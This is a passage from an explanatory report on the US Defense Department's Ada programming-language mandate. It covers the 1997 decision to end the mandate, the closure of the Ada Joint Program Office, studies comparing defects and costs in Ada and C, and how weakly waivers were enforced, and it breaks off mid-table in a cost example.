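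Managers may try to evade numerical limits like these, for example by dividing a program into several "subsystems" of 9,000 lines each. The committee recognised this risk and expected a new review of each project's software plan to catch most attempts. The review would replace the separate waiver procedure.

### What the $15 million was for

The department spent about $10 million on Ada in fiscal year 1994 and planned to spend essentially nothing in fiscal 1998, while the requirement remained in force. The committee considered it untenable to keep the requirement without the funding. Jovial and CMS-2, two older military languages, already received little or no central support, so only the projects that used them kept their tools up to date. If Ada lost its support too, each project would have to pay for its own compilers and interfaces, often duplicating work done elsewhere, and would have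 one more reason to avoid the language.

The National Research Council proposed the following annual budget:

| Purpose | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---:|
| **Contracts with outside organisations** | **11.5** |
| Tools and technology for warfighting software | 8.0 |
| University courses in Ada and software engineering | 1.5 |
| Interfaces between Ada and other software | 1.0 |
| Experts to maintain the language standard | 0.6 |
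| Upkeep of the compiler tests | 0.4 |
| **A central support office** | **3.5** |
| Information service and website | 1.0 |
| Training materials and help in moving to Ada 95 | 1.0 |
| Data on costs, defects and language use | 1.0 |
| Monitoring of compliance | 0.5 |

Of the $8 million for tools, about $3 million would pay for research projects, mostly in universities. The other $5 million would cover part of the cost of about 20 industrial projects. The committee wanted to support useful tools that companies would not build with their own money alone. It estimated existing spending in the Ada market at $200 million a year, so the whole programme would have added 7.5 percent.

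The committee did not expect Ada to become the main language for commercial software, or Ada compilers to become as cheap as ordinary C compilers. It thought a reasonable price for an Ada compiler would be that of a good C compiler plus the separate tools a C programmer needs to check for errors. This is a fairer measure of Ada's extra cost than comparing the compilers alone, because the Ada compiler does more of the checking.

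The committee also considered spending $2 million or $30 million a year. It thought the smaller amount would keep the existing code from becoming hopelessly obsolete but would not persuade new projects to choose Ada. The larger amount matched a 1991 plan that included trials of Ada 95 and research into later languages. By 1996 the best time for the trials had passed, and other agencies were paying for the research.

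Besides spending money, the department could set conditions when it bought computers and commercial software. In the mid-1980s, most hardware makers tried to ensure that an Ada compiler was available for their machines. By the 1990s, this burden had largely shifted to the contractors building each system, and the committee wanted to shift it back. Companies selling computers for warfighting systems would have to offer an Ada compiler when the machine came out, at a price and quality comparable to compilers for other languages. Suppliers of databases and operating systems would have to make all the functions that a weapon needed available to Ada programs, but they could write their products in any language.

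These conditions required much less of a commercial supplier than the original mandate had required of a contractor. A database company would only have to add one more interface to a product that usually already had several, and the committee thought this would cost relatively little.

### Whether the investment would pay for itself

The National Research Council calculated the return from a single benefit, cheaper maintenance of the Ada code already in weapons. It assumed that programmers would change 8 percent of the 50 million lines each year, at $40 per line:

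50 million lines × 0.08 × $40 = $160 million a year

It then assumed that the investment would improve Ada's tools by one step on the rating scale of COCOMO 2.0, the statistical cost model described earlier. Programmers' experience with the language and its tools would also rise by one step. If each improvement cut costs by 8 percent, the annual bill would fall to:

$160 million × 0.92 × 0.92 = about $135 million a year

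The saving of $25 million is $10 million more than the annual investment.

The committee used cautious values for several inputs. It cited data showing that programmers changed 11 percent of embedded control software each year, and estimates that each changed line of weapon software cost at least $75. With those figures, the maintenance bill would be about $412 million and the saving about $63 million. The committee also left out any benefit to new systems.

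The result depends much more on whether the spending would have improved both tools and experience. Improving only one would have saved $12.8 million, less than the programme's cost. To break even, the investment has to reduce a $160 million maintenance bill by a total of at least 9.4 percent.

The committee had data from 25 Air Force projects on the current state of tools and experience, but only a forecast of how they would change. It expected that over the next five years tools would improve with the investment and fall behind without it, and that qualified Ada programmers would become much harder to find if the department stopped paying for education. Both expectations are plausible, but the committee did not point to an earlier programme of this size that had raised the rating for either tools or experience.

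The benefits would also have taken time to arrive. If the annual saving had grown in equal steps from $5 million in the first year to $25 million in the fifth, the five-year total would have been $75 million, equal to what the department would have spent. The programme would have produced a net saving only from the sixth year.

The department would have had to maintain the 50 million lines even after ending the requirement, so it had a financial reason to keep supporting Ada, but not to keep requiring it in new weapons. The committee argued separately for the requirement, citing Ada's advantages in new warfighting software, but it put no dollar value on them.

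### Paige's decision

Paige at first seemed willing to keep the funding and drop the rule. *(unverified) Ada mandate cancelled (Greg A would be proud)* (Harbaugh, 1997), posted on 7 March 1997, contains two emails dated 27 February that appear to come from Paige, though Harbaugh could not vouch for them. In the first, Paige praised the study and accepted all its recommendations "with one exception": he wanted to stop requiring Ada for any system but keep it as the preferred language, particularly for weapons and command systems. He wrote that this would remove "the lone contentious point of resentment", and he thought reviews of software plans would produce the desired results without a mandate. In the second email, sent twelve minutes later, he wrote that he would also support the $15 million.

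The emails were probably genuine, because Susan Hansen, a Pentagon spokeswoman, used very similar words when she described Paige's position to John Keller, a reporter for the defence electronics trade press.

Paige signed the formal memorandum on 29 April. *Paige memo on USDoD Ada usage* (Garlington, 1997) reproduced its full text. The memorandum ended the Ada requirement for all software, including warfighting software, and projects no longer needed a waiver to use another language. *Weight of 1997-04-29 Paige Memo* (Brown, 1997) confirmed that the change took effect as soon as Paige signed, although his staff would revise the 1987 directive later.

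Paige kept some of the committee's advice. He told projects to choose a language as part of engineering the whole system, taking account of life-cycle costs, risks and the ability to work with other systems. He listed seven factors to consider and document, including safety and security requirements, the division of the system into components, the available tools, and long-term maintenance. Ada was to be "one of the languages considered".

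This was weaker than the position in the February emails. Paige no longer called Ada the preferred language and did not mention the $15 million. The committee had wanted major projects to pass a review of their software plans before proceeding, but Paige wrote only that officials "may" review the choice of language where appropriate. The final policy was close to what the Aerospace Industries Association had requested in 1996.

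In the discussion under Harbaugh's post, Charles Sampson asked how Paige could drop a requirement that Congress had written into its defence appropriations. Nobody there answered him. One possible answer is that the 1990 law applied only "where cost effective", which let the department decide project by project. Paige did not mention the law in his memorandum.

### How vendors and Ada supporters reacted

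Some Ada vendors welcomed the change. Jerry Rudisin, a vice president of Rational Software, told Keller that it could help Ada by reducing many engineers' hostility towards a language they had to use. Dewar, whose company, Ada Core Technologies, had a commercial interest in Ada, made a similar point in the discussion under Harbaugh's post. He added that a mandate limited to warfighting software would make Ada look unsuitable for other work, such as rewriting large Cobol systems. He thought the committee had been too ready to believe that fourth-generation languages could do such jobs.

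But Dewar wanted the preference for Ada to affect purchasing decisions. He pointed to an old federal rule that let agencies buy only computers with a validated Cobol compiler. The rule did not require anyone to write programs in Cobol, but it ensured that Cobol was available whenever it was the best tool. He thought that deciding even a few large hardware orders partly on Ada support would help, because most hardware makers supported Ada 95 less than they had supported Ada 83.

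Dave Wood, a product manager at the Ada vendor Aonix, suggested giving Ada bids an advantage of, say, 20 percent when the department compared bids. For the hypothetical payroll system described earlier, the department would treat the $12 million Ada bid as $9.6 million, which would beat the $10 million Cobol bid. Wood reasoned that if the government believed Ada saved money in the long run, it should be willing to pay for it at the start, and otherwise it should remove Ada from its contracts altogether.

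His proposal would have addressed the split between development and maintenance budgets more directly than the mandate or Paige's memorandum, because it would have changed which bid won. But 20 percent was only an example, and the size of the advantage would have needed evidence. Larry Kilgallen, another participant, objected that engineers would resent the proposal as one more government requirement and that Ada's reputation would suffer in the same way.

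Others doubted that any new policy would matter. David Emery, a part-time soldier, wrote that the department had never adequately enforced the mandate, and that a preference would be no more useful without enforcement. Crafts told Keller that "nothing really is going to change", since Ada had always been a default that projects could avoid with a good engineering argument. Yet he called the decision a mistake and warned of a return to the "software anarchy" of the 1970s. Crafts's two claims could both be true if an unenforced rule still discouraged some people from choosing other languages, but he gave no evidence of how many people it discouraged.

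Magnus Kempe (1997), the editor of the website Ada Home, thought that the mandate had reduced the number of languages but had failed because the department did not enforce it. He suspected that a protected market had made Ada vendors less innovative and expected competition to improve their products. He was more sceptical in June, after the details were public. In *Ada Waivers No Longer Required by US DoD* (Kempe, 1997), he went through Paige's list of factors and argued that an honest assessment of reliability, safety and maintenance would usually favour Ada. But he called commercial off-the-shelf software a vague notion and suspected that the factor on development tools was an escape clause for fourth-generation languages.

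### The end of the Ada Joint Program Office

The department had been preparing to withdraw its support for Ada before the committee reported. Hamilton and Pape (2017), in *Ada*, recalled well-founded rumours by May 1996 that the Defense Information Systems Agency, which ran the Ada Joint Program Office, intended to stop paying for the office's support work. John Hamilton had headed the office in the first half of 1997. According to Kempe, the department had planned to close it that June but cancelled the plan. The end of the mandate therefore does not fully explain the loss of central funding.

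The department requested no money for the office in fiscal 1998. The Senate Armed Services Committee objected, noting that a study the department had commissioned recommended $15 million. The office closed anyway in late September 1998, at the end of that fiscal year. It had been running on about $4 million a year, according to Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office*.

Much of the office's work went to the Ada Resource Association, a group of companies that sold Ada compilers and tools. The association took over the public information service and the programme for validating compilers, while the library was to go to a university. Taft, the committee member from Intermetrics, was the association's president by 1999.

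Hamilton worried about leaving validation to the vendors. Disputes over the tests could be hard to settle, and he thought companies whose own products were involved were poorly placed to handle them. He also expected the military to lose Ada training. More than 7,000 service members had learned the language at military academies and schools with direct support from the office, which had helped pay for courses, textbooks and compilers.

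Anthony Valletta, then acting in Paige's former post, had defended the withdrawal in a report to Congress in February 1998. He called Ada "a commercial success" with vendors and users who no longer depended on government projects. The National Research Council's committee, however, had concluded that the commercial market alone would not sustain the tools and skills needed for weapons. Valletta also wrote that department policy now placed all programming languages "on equal footing", a year after Paige had proposed keeping Ada as the preferred language.

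## Whether Ada software had fewer defects, and what it cost

Most comparisons from the 1980s and 1990s found fewer defects in Ada programs than in programs written in C or Fortran, but their results conflict on whether Ada cost more. The evidence comes from company records, consultants' databases and the experience of people who had worked with several languages. Nobody ran a controlled trial on a real weapon system, since that would have meant paying for the same large program twice.

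The National Research Council found that none of these studies had gone through rigorous peer review. Consultants and contractors kept most of the data private and used different rules to count lines of code, effort and defects. The Ada community had also collected far more data on its own language than anyone had on military projects in C.

### Two languages in one company

*Comparing Development Costs of C and Ada* (Zeigler, 1995) is the most detailed comparison. It uses the records of Verdix, a company that sold Ada compilers and related tools. Verdix started writing its products in C in 1983 and began using Ada as well in 1986, once good compilers existed. By 1991 it had about equal amounts of code in the two languages. Verdix had logged every change to its code. In 1994, when it merged with another toolmaker to form Rational Software, staff valuing the two companies realised they could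 use the log to compare the languages.

| Measure | C | Ada |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lines of code, without comments and blank lines | 1,508,695 | 1,272,771 |
| Estimated development cost per line | $10.52 | $6.62 |
| Fixes per thousand lines, mostly before release | 9.21 | 4.59 |
| Customer-reported defects per thousand lines | 0.676 | 0.096 |

In this study, 60 of the 62 programmers had worked in both Ada and C, using the same design methods, debugger and tests. A difference in skill between two teams therefore can't explain the result, as it could in most other comparisons. Of the programmers with substantial work in both languages, only three needed fewer fixes per feature in C.

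However, the C code included the largest parts of the product, and it was older, so customers had had more time to find its faults. Before release, C needed about twice as many fixes per line as Ada, but customers later reported seven times as many defects per line in C. Zeigler thought more errors in C had escaped testing. That may be right, but longer use would also widen the gap.

Ada may also have been used for easier work. To check this, Zeigler compared the ten most expensive parts of the product in each language. In these parts, C code needed 0.62 fixes per feature and Ada code needed 0.39, a ratio of about 1.6. The ratio across the whole product was about 2.1, so Ada seems to have helped less with difficult code.

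Verdix replaced a few of its C programs with Ada ones, though it never developed the same program independently in both languages. One was the optimiser, the part of a compiler that makes the translated program run faster. Over four years of service, customers reported 31 bugs in the C version, 13 of them critical. They reported 10 in the Ada version, 3 of them critical, although it did more and had three times as many lines. But different people had written the Ada version with a new design, and a company's second attempt at a program often benefits from the first.

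The study probably understates Ada's advantage, because Verdix took unusual care with its C code, adding many internal checks to make up for those the language lacked. In most compilations, one major part of the compiler spent more than 10 percent of its time running these checks. A less careful company would probably have had more trouble with C.

The cost figures are weaker than the defect figures. Zeigler estimated them by doubling the programmers' base salaries to cover overheads, and he called the result a rough guideline. He also worked for Rational, which had a large Ada business, though it sold tools for C and C++ too. The National Research Council considered his study one of the two soundest available, but its committee included a Rational employee.

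### What counts as the same amount of software

A cost or defect rate per line is a fair comparison only if a line does about the same amount of work in each language. The National Research Council calculated from Zeigler's data that a typical feature took 109 lines in Ada and 94 in C, which makes Ada about 16 percent longer. It corrected the ratios accordingly:

Cost: $10.52 ÷ $6.62 = 1.59, and 1.59 ÷ 1.16 = 1.37

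Defects: 0.68 ÷ 0.10 = 6.8, and 6.8 ÷ 1.16 = 5.9

On this basis, a feature written in C cost 1.37 times as much as one written in Ada and had 5.9 times as many customer-reported defects.

The 16 percent figure is less certain than it looks. The council's two figures match the sums of Zeigler's lines per feature for specification files and for body files. Dividing all the lines by all the features gives about 57 lines per feature in C and 55 in Ada, so no correction would be needed. Zeigler compared costs by feature and found that C cost 1.63 times as much as Ada.

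But his count of features may favor Ada. He appears to count an update to a specification and an update to a body as two features, and a new feature in Ada often requires both. Counting only the updates to bodies gives 21,639 features in C and 11,778 in Ada. The cost per feature is then almost equal, at about $734 in C and $717 in Ada, while C still has about 4.5 times as many customer-reported defects per feature. This method probably undercounts Ada's features, because many Ada specifications contained working code.

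Another approach is to measure what a program does for its users instead of how long it is. The usual unit is the function point, which analysts calculate from things like the program's inputs, outputs and files. Capers Jones, who collected data on software productivity, used it in 1994 to compare versions of a private telephone exchange across several telecommunications companies. According to the National Research Council, his figures put Ada between the other two languages:

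| | C | Ada | C++ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cost per function point | $2,966 | $1,760 | $1,180 |
| Delivered defects per function point | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Average lines per function point | 128 | 71 | 53 |

In these results Ada does better than C, but C++ is about a third cheaper than Ada and has slightly fewer defects. The last row, from a separate set of figures Jones published in 1995, made the council suspicious. C needed 1.8 times as many lines as Ada for the same function, cost 1.7 times as much and had 1.7 times as many defects. In most of the languages Jones covered, the cost also came to roughly $10,000 per delivered defect. Both cost and defects may simply reflect program length.

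Jones appears to have found hardly any difference between languages for a given amount of code. His averages work out at 2.3 defects per thousand lines in C, 2.4 in Ada and 2.6 in C++. The council thought he might be right that cost per line varied little, but his result for defects conflicted with every other set of data it had. It could not explain the conflict because it could not examine the underlying records.

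Jones and the council also disagree about which language needs more lines of code. By Jones's averages, a C program needs 80 percent more lines than an Ada program that does the same job, whereas the council read Zeigler as showing that the Ada program is 16 percent longer. Programming style and the type of application can change the number of lines greatly, and Jones's range for C++ ran from 30 to 125 lines per function point. A difference in cost of 20 or 30 percent per line is therefore too small to settle which language was cheaper.

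### Results from NASA, defence projects and Boeing

Verdix made programming tools, which are quite unlike missile software. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory had been collecting data since 1976 on its own projects, which calculated satellite orbits and movements. Its records covered 120 projects, 15 of them in Ada. Between 1988 and 1994, the Ada programs averaged 2.1 defects per thousand delivered lines, and the Fortran programs averaged 4.8.

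A later study by the laboratory, in 1995, found that Ada cost 40 percent less than Fortran for equivalent functions. Most of the saving came from generics, which let programmers write a piece of code once and adapt it to different types of data instead of repeating it, as Fortran programmers had to. This repetition also suggests that the defect comparison may have favored Fortran, since copying code that already works adds lines without adding many new errors.

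The laboratory's data are useful because it measured its projects carefully over many years. But its teams wrote familiar kinds of programs that did not have to respond to events within strict time limits, and they compared Ada with Fortran, an older language with few of Ada's protections. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how Ada would compare with C in weapons software.

Donald Reifer, a software consultant, had data on actual weapons. In 1996 he compared 190 recent projects, and his figures for military software were:

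| Type of military software | Cost per line: Ada | Cost per line: C | Defects per thousand lines: Ada | Defects per thousand lines: C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Command and control | $75 | $75 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Information systems | $30 | $25 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Telecommunications | $60 | $50 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Weapons in aircraft and spacecraft | $150 | $175 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Ground-based weapons | $80 | $65 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

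Ada programs had fewer defects than C programs in all five groups, and the proportional difference was largest in airborne and space weapons, where errors can be especially dangerous. C++ programs came between the two in four groups but had more defects than C programs in command and control. In airborne and space weapons, Ada programs also ran for an average of eight weeks before the next major repair, compared with three weeks for C programs.

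Ada cost about 20 percent more per line than C in three of the five groups. Whether it cost more for the same functions depends on how many lines each language needed. For ground-based weapons, Ada would be 32 percent cheaper than C using Jones's averages, but 43 percent more expensive using the council's figure of 16 percent more lines for Ada.

Reifer never published the underlying data, and the National Research Council could not tell how many of the projects used Ada, so it gave his results less weight than those from Verdix and NASA. His results do point in the same direction on defects, however, and they come from the software that the mandate was mainly about.

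The best-known counterexample to the claim that Ada software had fewer defects is the Boeing 777, which used Ada in 60 percent of its systems and 70 percent of its code. In an account published by the National Research Council, Leonard Tripp of Boeing's commercial aircraft group said the company found no correlation between the language a supplier used and the number of problems in a system.

If Boeing compared whole systems without adjusting for size, its result counts less against Ada than it seems to. The published shares imply that the average Ada system had about 1.6 times as many lines as the average system in another language, so the same number of problems per system would mean about 36 percent fewer per line. But Boeing may have adjusted for size, and Tripp gave no counts of problems.

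Another possible explanation is that makers of airliner software test and review it so thoroughly that the choice of language matters less. If so, a customer could get software of similar quality in C by paying for enough testing and review. Boeing's data do not show whether that would cost less than using Ada.

### Who chose Ada

Comparisons between projects can also mislead because a well-run company may be more willing to learn Ada and would probably produce better software in any language. Robert Kent of the Air Force's Electronic Systems Center told the National Research Council that Ada projects had a much higher success rate than others, citing several programs of more than a million lines. The council concluded from such cases that a mature software organisation would do better with Ada, but this does not show how much a less mature one would gain.

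A 1992 study at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the government, has the same difficulty. Effort normally grows faster than program size, because more people have to coordinate. Cost models express this with an exponent. If effort grows with size to the power of 1.2, a program ten times as large takes about 16 times the effort. The study found an exponent close to 1 for large Ada projects, so ten times the size took about ten times the effort. In other languages, effort rose even faster than the model predicted.

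That would be a very large saving on programs of more than 100,000 instructions, and it fits the idea that Ada's checked interfaces help teams work separately. But the military may also have given its largest Ada projects to its most capable contractors.

John McCormick came closer to a fair test with his students at the State University of New York in Plattsburgh. *Subtract C, Add Ada* (McCormick, 1995) describes a course in which teams of three or four wrote about 15,000 lines of code to control a model railway. The software had to run several trains at once, prevent collisions and handle faults such as derailed cars and stuck switches.

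For the first five years the students used C, and no team finished, even though McCormick gave them more of his own solution each year until he was supplying over half of the code. When he switched to Ada he had no code ready to give them and expected a disaster, but about half of the teams finished. After he added a couple of supporting modules, the share rose to about 75 percent.

The students did not choose between C and Ada, so the better ones could not have opted for Ada. None had used either language before, but they had learned to program in Pascal or Modula-2, which are much more like Ada than like C, and this probably gave Ada an advantage. The classes also took the course in different years, so McCormick's teaching and the equipment may have improved. He acknowledged that his teaching might have improved, but he considered the language the only real change.

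McCormick (2008) reported in *Ada And Software Engineering Education* that students had been building the same kind of system for more than two decades, each time in one 15-week semester. The difference in his early result was large, but it concerned whether beginners could finish a program at all. Professional teams usually can, and the Pentagon needed to know how many errors their finished programs would contain.

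### The cost of switching

The cost-per-line figures come mostly from teams that already had working tools. Verdix wrote its own Ada compilers, so it was in a much better position than a contractor starting its first Ada project. Adopting Ada also meant paying for compilers, training and the mistakes of the first few years.

GAO's *Programming Language* (1989) tried to work out what the Defense Department had spent on adopting Ada, and it could not arrive at a total. It found two partial figures:

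- Three organisations set up to promote Ada or better software engineering had received about $201 million in fiscal years 1982 to 1988. The Ada Joint Program Office accounted for about $60 million of this.
- Twenty-three projects to study Ada, demonstrate it or build tools for it were expected to cost about $190 million, including $139 million for tools.

The two figures overlap, because the organisations paid for some of the projects. They also include spending on software engineering that the department might have wanted with any language, but they leave out the cost of training staff, which GAO did not examine, and contractors' own spending on Ada.

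The services spent some of the money on tools they later abandoned. The Army spent about $32.6 million on a set of more than 70 Ada tools for a new family of battlefield computers. It cancelled the computers in 1984 and ended the tools project in 1986. The Navy then based its own system on the Army's work, at an expected cost of $79.7 million. It had little choice, because it used custom-built computers and commercial companies had no reason to make Ada compilers for them.

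The department could spread these large sums over the more than 50 million lines of Ada in its weapons by 1996. GAO's two figures add up to less than $8 per line, even though the total counts some spending twice. Writing a line of Ada for a weapon cost $80 or more, according to Reifer's figures. Later spending and training would raise the $8, but the central investment still looks modest compared with the cost of the software.

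The first projects to use Ada had to cope with whatever compilers existed. Even in the 1990s, Boeing's experience was mixed. Knowledgeable suppliers with mature tools became modestly more productive, but others struggled with the language's complexity and had to work around compiler problems. Tripp told the National Research Council that a key lesson was that the need for retraining "was not adequately understood".

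Zeigler found no such difficulty at Verdix. Three-quarters of its new staff had done substantial work in C and fewer than a quarter in Ada, yet newcomers needed fewer fixes in Ada than in C from their first six months. But they worked among Ada experts and had a large body of good Ada code to copy. McCormick's students also learned quickly, helped by their background in Pascal. The experienced programmers at Boeing's suppliers are probably a better guide to what an ordinary defence contractor faced. Their difficulties fit the high cost of inexperience in the model described earlier.

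Ada could also reduce performance. In a 1985 study for the Federal Aviation Administration, experts rated it far above C for reliability but last of five languages for efficiency. GAO found that for some weapons, Ada's supporting software and compiled programs were too large and too slow. One Army helicopter system for jamming enemy weapons had to respond in under four milliseconds. Engineers at the Software Engineering Institute advised projects to write such time-critical parts in assembly language and use Ada for the rest.

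Of the 100 projects that GAO examined, 69 were already using Ada with at least one other language, and 44 of these used assembly language. Mixing languages kept programs fast enough, but some of the code lost Ada's checks. The institute expected better compilers to reduce the problem, while some of its engineers thought Ada might also need changes.

### Errors that Ada could not prevent

Ada checks a program against limits its programmers declare, and those limits can be wrong. For example, a team might write navigation software for an aircraft and declare that the aircraft's speed will never exceed 300 metres per second. If another team later reuses the software in a faster aircraft, a correct reading above 300 will cause an error, and the program will stop in mid-flight unless someone has written code to handle the error.

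If the program had been written in C, it would probably have accepted the reading, and might then have worked or failed later. To avoid the failure in Ada, someone has to review the code's old assumptions and test it under the new conditions before reusing it. A policy that encourages reuse, as the Air Force's did, makes this review more important.

Ada was also far from eliminating errors. At Reifer's rates, a million lines of software for airborne weapons would contain about 300 errors after delivery in Ada and 800 in C. None of the studies measured how many of these errors could have caused an accident. Software with fewer defects probably has fewer dangerous failures, but a single error in a critical function can do more harm than hundreds of minor ones.

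### How much safer, and at what price

The National Research Council concluded that Ada software was more reliable and had fewer defects, but cautioned in an appendix that most of the data were too unscientific for strong conclusions. Both statements are defensible, because several independent sources agree that Ada software had fewer defects but differ widely on how many fewer. The difference ranges from almost nothing in Jones's figures, once adjusted for length, to a factor of about six at Verdix. For military software, Reifer's range of about 1.4 to 2.7 times as many defects in C as in Ada seems the most plausible, though nobody outside his company could check it.

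Zeigler and the NASA laboratory both considered design, testing, the use of existing code and other factors more important than language. Their view supports the experts who wanted the department to pay more attention to process.

The claim that Ada cost more is harder to defend as a general rule. Adopting it certainly cost money. For work after adoption, Verdix and NASA found Ada cheaper, Reifer's results varied with the type of software, and Jones found it cheaper than C but more expensive than C++. The council found the evidence too weak to conclude that Ada saved money, though it thought one could make a case for savings in critical weapon software.

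Reifer's figures allow a rough estimate of what a buyer would have paid for each defect avoided, assuming a line of Ada did as much as a line of C. In ground-based weapons, Ada cost an extra $15,000 per thousand lines and avoided 0.3 defects, or $50,000 per defect avoided. In military information systems, the figure was about $1,700. A defect in a payroll program may well cost more than $1,700 to find and repair after delivery, and a defect in a missile can cost far more than $50,000. In airborne and space weapons, Ada code was $25 a line cheaper.

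## How the waiver system worked and why projects bypassed it

Ada's checks helped the Defense Department only in software written in Ada, and many contractors used other languages. David Emery and Magnus Kempe both wrote in 1997 that the department had never properly enforced the mandate, and the evidence on waivers mostly supports them. Stricter enforcement might not have saved the mandate, however, because the department had too few people who could judge the waiver requests it would have received.

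### Who could grant a waiver

Under the 1987 directive, each service ran its own waiver process, and officials far above the project usually made the decision. In the mid-1980s the Navy gave this authority to the commander of its Space and Naval Warfare Systems Command, according to GAO. The Army gave it to an assistant secretary and then reassigned it twice. The National Research Council found that by 1996 requests went to Emmett Paige's office or to the services' acquisition executives, the senior officials in charge of buying weapons.

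The Air Force's route was especially long. *Legislative Mandate for Ada (AF Policy)* (Tarbox, 1990) reproduced the rules that Lloyd Mosemann issued in August 1990. A request passed from the unit through the base, the major command, the relevant branch of the Air Staff and the headquarters communications staff. It then went to the acquisition chief's office, which alone could approve it. The project needed approval before sending companies the final request for proposals, so a slow decision could delay the whole contract.

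Projects could sometimes file a simpler "exception request", which went no further than the communications staff and did not need a full cost analysis. Such a request could cover, for example, a special routine in another language within an Ada program. Some software needed no paperwork, including programs with a useful life of less than three years and products, such as car diagnostic systems, that came with software the Air Force would not maintain.

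Asking for a waiver also took more work than using Ada. In a letter reproduced in *Air Force's Interpretation of Ada "Cost Effective Policy"* (Kee, 1991), Mosemann interpreted the new law as treating Ada as cost-effective unless a project showed otherwise, so only projects seeking a waiver had to do a full life-cycle cost analysis.

The letter also limited how much of the initial cost of tools and training a project could count against Ada. Mosemann wanted projects to spread that cost over all expected future Ada projects, and to count no more than half of it in their own analysis. A project that needed $2 million of tools and training could count at most $1 million. This made sense for the Air Force as a whole, which would use the tools again. But if nobody else contributed, the first project still had to pay the full $2 million, so Ada could look cheaper in the analysis even when it would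 cost the project more.

### Different rules in each service

GAO found in 1991 that the services had different rules for when a project needed a waiver. The strictest required one for any code not in Ada, while the most lenient required one only if such code made up more than about 15 percent of the total. A system with 10 percent of its code in C would therefore have needed a waiver under the first rule but not the second.

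The services also treated commercial software differently. *Navy's Ada Policy* (DePriest, 1991) quotes the Navy's interim rules of June 1991, which required an exception request for commercial off-the-shelf software, even if nobody would modify it. The Navy kept the request for at least five years. The Air Force required nothing for the same product. The Navy exempted software for small processors with less than 256K of memory, as well as single-site projects that cost less than $50,000 to develop and less than $5,000 a year to maintain.

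A working group had already drafted a common policy, and the department told GAO it would clarify the rules by the end of 1991. Five years later the National Research Council still found that staff applied the waiver policy unevenly.

An office in the Air Force Materiel Command, which buys and supports the service's weapons, asked whether the law still required Ada. Marilyn Corbin, a lawyer at the command, answered on 16 July 1996 that it did, where cost effective, because Congress had made the requirement permanent in the appropriations act for 1993. Garlington (1996) posted the legal memorandum in *AFMC Position on Ada Law*.

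### What the number of waivers implies

Few projects asked for waivers even in the first years of the mandate. GAO counted the requests that the services received up to the end of 1987:

| Service | Period | Requests | Approved |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Air Force | 1984–87 | 5 | 5 |
| Army | 1984–87 | 10 | 4 |
| Navy | 1985–87 | 43 | 23 |

By July 1988 the Navy had refused two waiver requests and returned one for more information. The other 17 had all been pending for more than six months. The Navy's count left out the custom-built computers in its ships and aircraft. Tools for using Ada on those machines did not exist yet, so the Navy didn't ask their program managers to apply for waivers.

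The numbers stayed low after Congress passed the law. The National Research Council learned that the services had granted 31 waivers since 1992: 3 in the Army, 14 in the Navy and 14 in the Air Force. It compared this with a 1994 inventory of the department's mission-critical software. Conventional high-order languages accounted for 79 percent of that software, and their shares were:

| Language | Share of code in conventional languages |
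|---|---:|
| Ada | 33% |
| Other approved languages | 37% |
| C | 22% |
| C++ | 3% |

The council concluded that only a very small percentage of the many projects that did not use Ada had asked for a waiver. It reasoned that almost any software produced in another language since 1987 would have needed one, and that the services granted most requests, so there should have been many more approvals if projects were following the procedure.

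This argument is weaker for the other approved languages. Military software often stays in service for more than 20 years, so much of the code in Fortran, Jovial and similar languages was probably older than the mandate. The Air Force also let projects keep an old language unless they altered more than a third of the code at one time. The council reported that about 11 percent of the code in embedded control software changed each year. At that rate, programmers could change as many lines as the original program contained in about nine years without reaching the limit.

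C is harder to explain as a holdover from older projects, because the rules protected those projects only if their choice of language had followed earlier policy, and C had never been on the approved list. The inventory contained nearly 50 million lines of mission-critical Ada, so the shares imply about 33 million lines of C and 4.5 million of C++. If the 31 waivers had covered all of this code, they would have averaged about 1.2 million lines each. Including the 32 approvals from the 1980s lowers the average to about 600,000 lines, which is still implausibly large.

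Some of the C was probably legitimate. The services granted waivers between 1988 and 1991 that neither count includes, and contractors could maintain their own products in any language. Under the looser rule that GAO described, C could also make up to 15 percent of an Ada system without a waiver, but this would have covered only about 9 million lines even if every Ada system had used the full allowance. The figures therefore suggest that there was a lot of unauthorised C, although they don't show how many projects broke the rules.

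People who worked with the department gave similar accounts. Nielsen (1996), writing from an address at the contractor Logicon, described what he had learned from talking to program managers in *Re: Once again, Ada absent from DoD SBIR solicitation*. He said projects were widely ignoring the mandate and mostly not seeking waivers, even for operational software that supported military missions. They usually justified this by saying the system would contain a lot of commercial software that did not support Ada. This is one contractor's report of private conversations, and he named no projects. In an interview reposted in *Re: Ada Usage on Navy Programs*, a Navy official rated all three services' compliance as "only slightly better than unsat" (unsatisfactory).

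The council heard enough similar testimony to conclude that many projects had ignored or manipulated the waiver policy. It gave no count either, but its conclusion is stronger evidence than the internet posts because the council drew on briefings from many parts of the department.

### Why projects were unlikely to get caught

The department didn't know which projects were using Ada. In October 1987 it gave GAO a list of 123. By the following March, the Air Force had supplied 34 more, and GAO's staff had found another 41 while visiting five locations. The Ada Joint Program Office relied on voluntary reports, and its director told GAO that managers had little incentive to submit them.

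The department had no full list of software projects and their languages, so the main written evidence of departures from Ada was the waiver requests. Managers who used another language without requesting a waiver usually left no record, and the department could mistake the lack of requests for compliance.

Hagerty (1992), in *ADA AND THE MANDATE*, described a conversation with Dave Kilian, an aide to the House subcommittee on defence appropriations who said he had drafted the Ada law. According to Hagerty, Kilian said that the Department of Defense had reported very few waiver requests, which suggested that everyone was complying. Hagerty answered that commands might not be requesting waivers, and Kilian agreed that this was possible.

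Hagerty also pointed out that the law had no penalties. Kilian agreed, but said Congress could not add any without evidence of widespread violations, and could not challenge a command without specific information. Hagerty's post is the only source for this conversation, and he was an open critic of the mandate. If his account is accurate, Congress needed evidence of violations before it could act, but the department had no system for collecting it.

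The department could have penalized projects without action by Congress, by refusing to accept their software or to fund their next stage. But Route Fifty reported in 1996 that neither Paige nor any other Pentagon official had cracked down on developers who used another language without a waiver.

### A manager's three choices

A manager who preferred another language could use Ada anyway, ask for a waiver, or use the other language without asking. The following example uses illustrative figures to compare what each choice would cost the manager's own project.

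Suppose using Ada instead of C would add $500,000 to development costs. A waiver request would cost $200,000 in analysis and delay and have an 80 percent chance of success. If the project manager used C without a waiver, there would be a 2 percent chance that someone would notice and order changes costing $2 million.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---:|
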